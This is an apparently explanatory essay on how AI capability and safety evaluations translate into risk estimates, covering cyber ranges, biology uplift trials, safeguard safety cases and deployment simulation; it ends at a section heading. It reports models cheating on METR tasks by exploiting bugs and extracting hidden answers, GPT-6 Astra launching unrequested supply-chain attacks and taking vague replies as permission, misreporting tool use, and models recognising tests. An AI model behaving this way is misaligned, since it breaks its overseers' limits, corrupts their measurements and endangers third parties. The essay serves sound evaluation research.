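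### How much a fail should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, here meaning that it has the ability needed for a particular harm. Harmless AI models fail the test 95% of the time, and dangerous ones fail it 30% of the time, because the testing is imperfect. After a fail, the chance that the AI model is dangerous is:

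(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 7%

If dangerous AI models fail the test only 2% of the time, the same failed test leaves about a 0.5% chance that the model is dangerous. The two developers would report identical results, even though one developer's model would be 14 times as likely to be dangerous as the other's.

| Dangerous AI models that fail | Harmless AI models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
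|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 7% | 78% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 38% |

Better testing in the second row makes a fail much more reassuring but barely changes the meaning of a pass. The third row describes an easy test of something the harm does require, such as basic knowledge of virology. Nearly every dangerous AI model would pass it, and so would many harmless ones, so a fail is good evidence of safety but a pass is weak evidence of danger. Developers who use easy tests to rule out danger can therefore reasonably say that a pass shouldn't cause alarm. But once AI models start passing, the developer no longer has this evidence of safety and needs a harder test.

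The 30% could have two causes. Perhaps one dangerous AI model in ten could do the harm without the tested ability, and the evaluators miss the ability in 22% of the others. Even if the evaluators never missed the ability, dangerous AI models would still fail the test 10% of the time, and a model that failed would have a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. To get that chance down to 0.5%, the evaluators would also need to test a task that fewer dangerous models could do the harm without being able to perform.

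Running more tests helps less than it appears to, because tests can share flaws. If an AI model failed two independent tests, each with the 30% miss rate, the chance of danger would fall to about 2.4%. If both tests used the same poor scaffolding, the second failure could add almost no evidence, and the chance would stay near 7%. Evaluators rarely publish a miss rate, but they could roughly estimate one by running the whole procedure on a model known to have the ability and counting how often they fail to find it.

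*Declare and Justify* recommends that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts checking them. It also recommends that regulators halt development when a developer can't justify them. Barnett and Thiergart believe nobody currently knows how to justify several of the assumptions about AI systems acting on their own, so this rule might halt development of any model powerful enough to need it. They may well accept that result. Someone who doesn't can still support the publication requirement, because a regulator can't judge a failed test without knowing what the developer assumed.

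### One AI model with three scores

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a pass before they can do any of this arithmetic. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases the model extracted information about the expected answers that should have been hidden.

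| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | METR gave none |

If a risk model set a threshold of 40 hours, roughly a working week, counting attempts that involved cheating as failures would put GPT-5.6 Sol below it, while counting them as successes or leaving them out would put it above. None of these methods is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success assumes the model could have done the work, which nobody observed. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, where data was most valuable.

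The best way to score cheating also depends on the harm. A stolen answer is no evidence that an AI model could do months of research without help, but finding and exploiting a bug in the test is the relevant ability if the worry is that the model could break out of its restrictions. A risk model that uses one number from METR for both purposes would be wrong about at least one of them.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This reasoning is sensible, but METR's own test did little to support the conclusion. The trend could also mislead, since the test was supposed to detect any AI model that broke from it.

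### An attack on an undefended network

Even when a test is scored honestly, a pass applies only to the conditions of that test. UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker has to take over in 32 steps, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The same AI model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which test single skills, so chaining the skills together was evidently harder.

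The network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. The test also didn't penalize the AI model for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network, and said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

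Even weak monitoring could greatly reduce an attacker's success rate over 32 steps. Suppose each step carried a 5% chance of detection, and detection ended the attack. The attacker would go undetected 0.95³², or 19%, of the time, and the success rate would fall from 30% to about 6%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to 22%. An analyst can't tell from a test without defenders which detection rate is more realistic, and an AI model with information about the monitoring might take a route that is harder to detect. UK AISI plans to build defended networks, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best AI models.

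Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which targets an industrial control system. The AI model got stuck in the ordinary office IT systems that came first and never reached much of what the test was meant to measure, so UK AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems. UK AISI also expected better results in its simulations if it allowed more computing power.

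A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and on "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI, as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The Decoder reports that no AI model had passed "Cooling Tower" before. The newer version may have gained abilities in training, so its success doesn't prove that the April version could have passed. Still, a safety claim based on the April failure would have gone out of date within a month. Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar objection to forecasting from tests, which works only if warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does.

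Testing an AI model only a few times adds another uncertainty. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker who can try 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once, if nobody notices the failures.

### Novices in a laboratory

Capability tests leave out the person who might use the AI model. A randomised trial can include such people by comparing a group given AI with a group that goes without. The trial measures one link in a risk model, usually the effect of AI on the chance that a certain kind of person completes a certain kind of task.

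*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions. Everyone could use the internet, and about half also had the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

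The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show that AI reduced people's success, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

Other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also analysed all the tasks together, using a statistical method they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval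 of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling.

Novices using AI did much worse than benchmark scores might suggest. OpenAI's o3, one of the models they could use, had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But experts wrote those questions, and a novice who doesn't know what has gone wrong can't ask them. The models also often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

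The non-significant result is a kind of fail, so the earlier arithmetic applies to it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had, by their calculation, only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Someone who initially thought a doubling was 20% likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should still think it about 14% likely. The estimated range is more informative than the lack of significance, since it suggests that effects above 2.62-fold on a typical task are unlikely.

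The trial also supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. An attacker with more experience, more time or AI tools built for biology could benefit more than these novices did.

### From one step to four

If a risk modeller applies the 1.4 to each of four successive steps in an attack, the whole attack becomes 1.4⁴, or about 3.8, times as likely to succeed with AI. The ends of the interval give 0.74⁴ ≈ 0.3 and 2.62⁴ ≈ 47. The four-step estimate is therefore nearly useless, because AI could cut the chance of success by 70% or multiply it by 47.

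This calculation assumes that AI has the same effect on every step, including steps the trial never tested, such as obtaining materials. It assumes that the effect is just as large for people who have already completed the earlier steps. It also assumes that the errors are perfectly correlated, so that if 1.4 is too low for one step, it is too low by the same amount for all of them. If the errors were independent, the range would shrink to roughly 1 to 13. The errors are probably partly correlated, because some of the uncertainty is about AI in general and some is about individual tasks.

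The upper figure of 2.62 is impossible for some steps. Without AI, 55.3% of novices succeeded at growing cells, and multiplying that rate by 2.62 gives 145%. A ratio measured on difficult tasks can't apply to easy ones, where there is much less room for improvement.

A risk model that multiplied the typical effect of 1.4 across the three core tasks in Hong and colleagues' experiment would predict that AI makes completing all of them about 2.7 times as likely. That is roughly double the estimate of 1.32 from their statistical analysis, which had an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and in the raw results the AI group did slightly worse. One reason for the gap is that AI didn't help equally with everything, and the one small step at which the AI group did no better was finishing the DNA assembly. Another may be that the few people capable of completing every task needed the least help.

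Even a correct ratio can't be converted into a probability of success without a baseline. If a novice without AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all four steps, a 3.8-fold increase raises it to about 4 in 10,000.

### Written tasks and newer AI models

Effects are much larger in trials done on paper or at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports a 2026 study in which novices did eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes another study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

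These figures measure different things. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10% of people write a feasible protocol without AI, 4.7 times the odds means about 34% do with it, which is 3.4 times as many. More importantly, these numbers belong in the planning step of a risk model, and Hong and colleagues' estimate belongs in the laboratory step. Applying the 4.16 to a whole attack would assume that accurate answers at a computer turn into live virus at the same rate, but Hong and colleagues' novices had trouble with that step.

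CSIS recommends measuring how much closer an AI model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given what that actor already has. By this standard, a trial with novices can't establish the risk from trained biologists, who already know how to handle cells and might need only help with planning.

The AI models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using AI models from 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of novices using 2026 models, but it involved no laboratory work. The trial compared Beam, the company's open-weight model, with another, Kimi K3, and the company concluded that Beam gave no material uplift. With such a small sample, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, it also doesn't measure uplift over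 people working without AI.

The delay has partly practical causes. One of the people behind the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), says that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. A developer that releases an AI model every few months can't wait for eight weeks of laboratory work and then analysis. It can use an older trial as a starting point, but it has to estimate how much the newer AI model has improved, usually from the same benchmarks that the trial was supposed to check.

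### Forecasts of harm tied to a test result

Some researchers have asked experts to link a test result directly to harm, skipping the steps in between. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. They asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028, by attack or accident, that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures troubleshooting.

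Most of the experts didn't expect an AI model to pass the test until after 2030. The researchers then found, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that o3 had already passed it by April 2025. This result doesn't establish that the risk was now 1.5%, because an expert who imagined a model passing by early 2026 may also have imagined AI advancing much faster than expected in every way. Since passing the test doesn't itself cause epidemics, the extra 1.2 percentage points would partly reflect that faster progress.

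A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't simply adopt the higher figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about Hong and colleagues' trial before its results came out. By then o3 had met the condition, yet their median forecast for a very similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because a different group answered a slightly different question. Still, if the earlier answers had described a stable link between the test and the harm, one would expect a higher forecast.

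These forecasters also expected AI to help the novices far more than it did. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists predicted 40%, and forecasters with strong records predicted 16%. After learning the results, the group lowered its median forecast of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised it to 0.7%. They evidently regarded laboratory skill as one obstacle among several, since a fivefold increase in the success rate only about doubled their estimate of the risk.

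That seems a sensible way to treat a trial, though little evidence supports the numbers themselves. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that is far larger than the move from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts are better evidence of which results would change informed people's minds than of how likely an epidemic is. Researchers can also test the median prediction that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 AI models.

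The median expert in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. So even after a very bad test result, most of the estimated risk would depend on whether these safeguards were in place.

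### Whether the evidence supports the claims

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four early studies of whether AI helps people plan a biological attack. The most alarming, a 2023 exercise at MIT, had no comparison group. Two others found no significant uplift, and in the fourth a developer reported "minor uplift" without giving the sample size. All four examined information and planning, although an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Peppin and colleagues recommended studying all the steps an attack requires and concluded that the scientific evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biology.

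Their point about the chain still holds, and Hong and colleagues' trial provides some of the evidence they wanted. But their conclusion was stronger than the studies supported. The two null results came from trials with 45 and 100 participants, and small trials with no significant result can't show that an effect is absent. Their summary of planning help is also out of date, because more recent computer-based trials found larger effects.

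In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and accused developers of claiming safety from results that look dangerous. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but couldn't yet do so. However, o3 matched or beat experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and the company didn't explain why this fell short or what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold for biological weapons without making clear which results the judgement depended on.

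He also argued that the companies' tests understated what their AI models could do. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 on one set of research tasks for an AI model that METR had got to score 0.51. Google DeepMind raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. In Bayesian terms, both mistakes increase the share of dangerous AI models that fail the tests.

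One commenter defended very high thresholds, arguing that benchmarks don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so AI models score far better on them than they perform in real work. The laboratory trial later gave this argument some support, at least for novices. The companies may have reached the same conclusion, but they didn't publish this argument for it, and the commenter agreed that Anthropic should have explained its thinking. A company that believes a high score is harmless because novices can't use the answers should state that belief, so that others can test it and reassess the risk if it stops being true.

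For biology and cyber, OpenAI no longer relies on failed capability tests to argue that its AI models are safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as having High capability in both areas, and says that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. This avoids most of the problems with inferring safety from a failed test, but it means OpenAI has to show that the safeguards work. OpenAI still says that none of the three models reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That claim does depend on what the models can't do, and METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard that is to measure.

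## Writing down the deployment that an evaluation assumes

A developer that releases a dangerous AI model behind safeguards is making a claim about a particular deployment, with certain users, tools and defences. An evaluation also assumes a particular deployment, because the evaluator decides who will use the AI model, which tools it gets, how long it can keep trying, which safeguards are on and what kind of network or laboratory surrounds it. The score holds under those conditions. If a summary moves from the score to "the risk of release" without stating them, readers have to imagine the deployment, and they will probably imagine different ones.

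UK AISI's hardest hacking test, "Zero Energy", illustrates how many conditions can matter. It is a simulated company network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

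Some conditions made the attack easier. The AI models had no safeguards, no security team was responding to alarms, and UK AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also let the AI models reach internal services from the start, though Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they still had no login credentials. UK AISI plans to test the next version starting both from outside the network and from inside it.

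The AI models might also have done better with better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI regards their results as a minimum. The effect of the test network is harder to judge. It was smaller and simpler than a real company's, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports an official's view that it may be more secure than many live ones. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

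UK AISI often chooses easy test conditions on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled, to find out what AI models can do. That is sensible for a capability evaluation, but a risk estimate based on the results has to account for every condition that will differ after release.

### A list to fill in

An evaluator could fill in the following list twice, once for the test and once for the planned release. Wherever the two versions differ, the risk estimate needs a correction. For misuse, the estimate uses the four terms from the earlier calculation: actors, attempts, chance of success and damage. For accidents, the expected loss is the number of uses times the failure rate per use times the damage.

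| Entry | What to write down | Term it changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact AI model, and any training after the test | Chance of success, failure rate | Greater capability raises an attacker's chance; safety training may lower the failure rate |
| Users | Who gets access, and what checks they face | Actors | Wider access raises it; identity checks lower it |
| Volume | Requests or tasks per day | Attempts, uses | Expected harm rises in proportion |
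| Tasks | What people ask for, and how clearly they set limits | Failure rate | Vague limits raise it |
| Tools | What the AI system can read, change and send | Chance of success, damage | More permissions raise both |
| Effort | Computing budget, retries and human help | Chance of success | More effort raises it |
| Safeguards | Which ones are on, and what share of attempts they stop | Attempts, chance of success | Stronger safeguards lower both |
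| Surroundings | The target's defences, monitoring and backups | Chance of success, damage | Good defences lower both; neglected systems raise both |
| Recognition | Whether the AI model could tell it was in a test | Failure rate | The real rate is higher if the AI model behaves better in tests |
| Response | How soon somebody notices a problem and fixes it | Attempts that succeed, damage | Delay raises both |

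Correcting only one entry can be worse than correcting none. The earlier estimate of $10 million a year assumed 100 actors who each make 2 attempts with a 5% chance of success. Suppose the released safeguards stop 80% of attempts, but attackers spend more than the testers did, which doubles their chance of success, and wider access triples the number of actors:

300 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $12 million a year

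A developer that corrected only for its safeguards would report $2 million.

Whether a test condition counts as a mistake depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a computing budget that cuts an agent off before it finishes. If the benchmark is supposed to measure the agent's general hacking ability, the score is wrong. If it is only supposed to measure what the agent can do on that budget, the score is right but may not apply to somebody with a larger one.

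### Failures too rare for the test

The difference in volume between a test and a release is often enormous. Suppose an AI system gives a dangerous answer once in every million requests. The chance that a test of 10,000 requests misses this failure is:

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A failure that occurs once in a million requests will happen about 100 times a day, or about every 15 minutes, in a system that handles 100 million requests a day. The developer could still have tested the system carefully and truthfully reported no failures.

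A test with no failures puts only a weak upper limit on the failure rate. If none of 10,000 independent requests fails, the 95% upper limit is about 3 in 10,000, which would allow 30,000 failures a day at 100 million requests a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, the developer would need to test about 3 million requests. These figures apply only if the test requests resemble real ones, so the upper limit doesn't hold if attackers send requests that the testers never thought of.

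*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the Quebec AI institute Mila and UC Berkeley, describes a way to get more information out of a small test. An AI model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once might work on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Two requests that failed in a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest ones.

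Their method forecasts how high these probabilities will get as the number of requests grows. Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. They convert it to a score:

ψ(n) = −ln(−ln Q(n))

Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, this score should rise roughly linearly with ln *n* when *n* is large. The researchers fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

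A simplified version with two measured points shows what this implies:

| Requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a third. Probably none of the 1,000 test requests would have produced a harmful answer on a single try, but the forecast includes a request that would produce one about once in 60 tries.

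Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how likely the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 was to draw a harmful response. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. But the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. For speed, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the method's predictions of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

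The forecasts rely on so few points that changing one can shift them substantially. If the second measurement in the table had been 1 in 32,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be about 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60. The researchers also never went beyond a thousandfold increase in volume, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to 100 million is a 100,000-fold increase. The line may continue that far, as they expect, but nobody has tested it.

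A more serious limit is that the test and the deployment must draw on the same kinds of request. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who don't adapt. Once someone shares a trick that works, the worst request no longer comes from the population the developer sampled. The method seems best suited to failures that ordinary users stumble on, and to developers who can keep refitting the line to recent traffic.

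### From safeguard tests to expected harm

A forecast of harmful answers leaves out who receives the answers and what those people can do with them. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) connect the strength of safeguards to expected harm for a hypothetical AI assistant that runs on its developer's servers. They assume that the model could help somebody cause large-scale harm, so the argument for release depends on the safeguards.

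The developer collects requests that a novice attacker would need to make. It pays skilled testers to get useful answers despite the safeguards and records how long each answer takes. It grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the AI model would give without safeguards. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the total.

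Experts then estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the damage per success, *D*. They also estimate how long attackers persist, as a distribution *f(t)*, and the chance *p(t)* that an attacker who persists for time *t* will succeed. The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift. The developer models safeguards as a delay. If an attacker could reach a certain chance of success after one month with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another two months, the attacker reaches the same chance after three months.

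Suppose 100 novices try every year, 90 give up after three months and 10 after a year, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The safeguards triple the time all the work takes.

| | Chance after 3 months | Chance after 12 months | Expected successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 | $1.9 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 8% | 2.6 | $26 million |
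| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.52 | $5.2 million |

The percentages in the last row are what the unprotected assistant would offer after one month and four months. The safeguards reduce the uplift from $24.1 million to $3.3 million, so a developer with a $5 million limit on uplift could release the assistant.

That conclusion depends on a long list of deployment assumptions:

- The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, along the one route to harm that the developer studied.
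- The test requests represent what real attackers would ask.
- The released safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones, and they stay in place.
- The testers are more skilled on average than the novices, have at least the same resources and want to succeed.
- The AI model behaves in the test as it will in use.
- The developer hasn't overestimated the time that attackers lose to account bans.
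- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and the attempts are independent and evenly spread.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and don't benefit from making more than a set number per day.
- The developer notices rising risk and corrects it within a month.

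Clymer and colleagues say that some of the assumptions in the calculation are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. This is hard to do for the assumption of a fixed number of attempts. If the assistant attracts 50 more novices who behave like the others, the harm rises to $7.8 million and the uplift to $5.9 million, which is over the limit. A developer who allowed for them by putting 150 attempts into the formula would get an uplift of $4.95 million, just under the limit, because the formula would also count 150 attempts in the world without the assistant. To be conservative, the developer would have to use a different number for each world.

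The one-month response time is reasonable only for slow attacks. In an example, Clymer and colleagues simulated a complete failure of the safeguards and found that risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still had months of work to do. Hacking that takes hours, as the hacking in Zero Energy did, would leave no such margin. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks, and harms that need only a few requests, as an open problem. They also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement. Still, a critic can see which assumption to dispute and calculate how much it affects the result.

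### An attack that nobody requested

Safeguards also matter for accidents, and testers often remove them to see what the AI model does on its own. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside its assigned task. In the findings, published on 28 September 2026, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (putting malicious code into software that others rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests.

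UK AISI ran the tests with Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that should block this kind of activity, turned off. Astra often asked for permission to attack. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the behaviour fell substantially when UK AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, although Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

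The 29.2% is therefore a failure rate for one kind of task, under one set of instructions, without a safeguard that the released system has. To estimate how often the released system would do this, an analyst also needs to know how many real tasks resemble the test and how many attacks the safeguards would miss. Suppose people give Astra 10 million tasks a day, 1 in 100,000 resembles the test, and the safeguards miss 5% of attacks:

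10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.292 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5 attacks a day

If only 1 task in 10 million resembles the test, the estimate is about one attack every ten weeks. An analyst can't use the test to choose between these estimates.

The test gives strong evidence that OpenAI can't rely on the AI model alone to stay within its limits. A customer or employee who used Astra without the classifiers would be closer to the tested conditions, as would anyone whose instructions left the limits vague. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than the 29.2% figure, because the test conditions were much the same for both models. UK AISI thought Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and said that sandboxing and monitoring may be needed in addition to OpenAI's standard safeguards.

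UK AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, because an AI model might behave better if it suspects a test, or attack more freely if it concludes that nobody will get hurt. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and went ahead because it believed the action was harmless. UK AISI still counted these cases as failures to follow instructions.

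OpenAI reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from a simulation of internal coding work. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, or about 0.06% and 0.13%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI used everyday tasks and UK AISI used security work that offered an opportunity to attack. An analyst would rate Astra as safer than Sol for ordinary coding but more dangerous for loosely supervised security testing.

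### Replaying real conversations

Testing on everyday tasks requires a sample of what people really do. OpenAI has such a sample, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how the company can use it. The researchers take conversations between users and an earlier AI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

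They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tool use, and fixed their predictions before looking at the results.

When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where OpenAI also had a conventional test. The conventional tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. The simulation's predictions of exact rates were less impressive. Overall, they were about as accurate as assuming that nothing would change from the previous AI model, mostly because many rates barely moved.

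The largest prediction error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browsing tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product. They estimate that no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

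AI agents are harder to test this way because their actions change files and websites that the developer can't easily recreate. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, with access to the original files and records of past tool responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The study used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, whose requests are probably very different from the public's.

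Replaying conversations is weakest for deliberate misuse. The ChatGPT sample contains only users who let OpenAI train on their data, and it leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and customers who connect their own software to the model. A careful attacker might be in any of the excluded groups. The recorded users were also talking to an older model, and people may attempt more with a better one. Rare disasters are likely to be missing as well, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Clymer and colleagues' paid testers look for the requests that a random sample would miss, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

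Outsiders can't usually see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) present this as a way for governments and independent researchers to test AI models under realistic conditions. The method is a useful check on a developer's claims about ordinary chat, but WildChat is too old to represent how people use agents now.

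### When an AI model recognises a test

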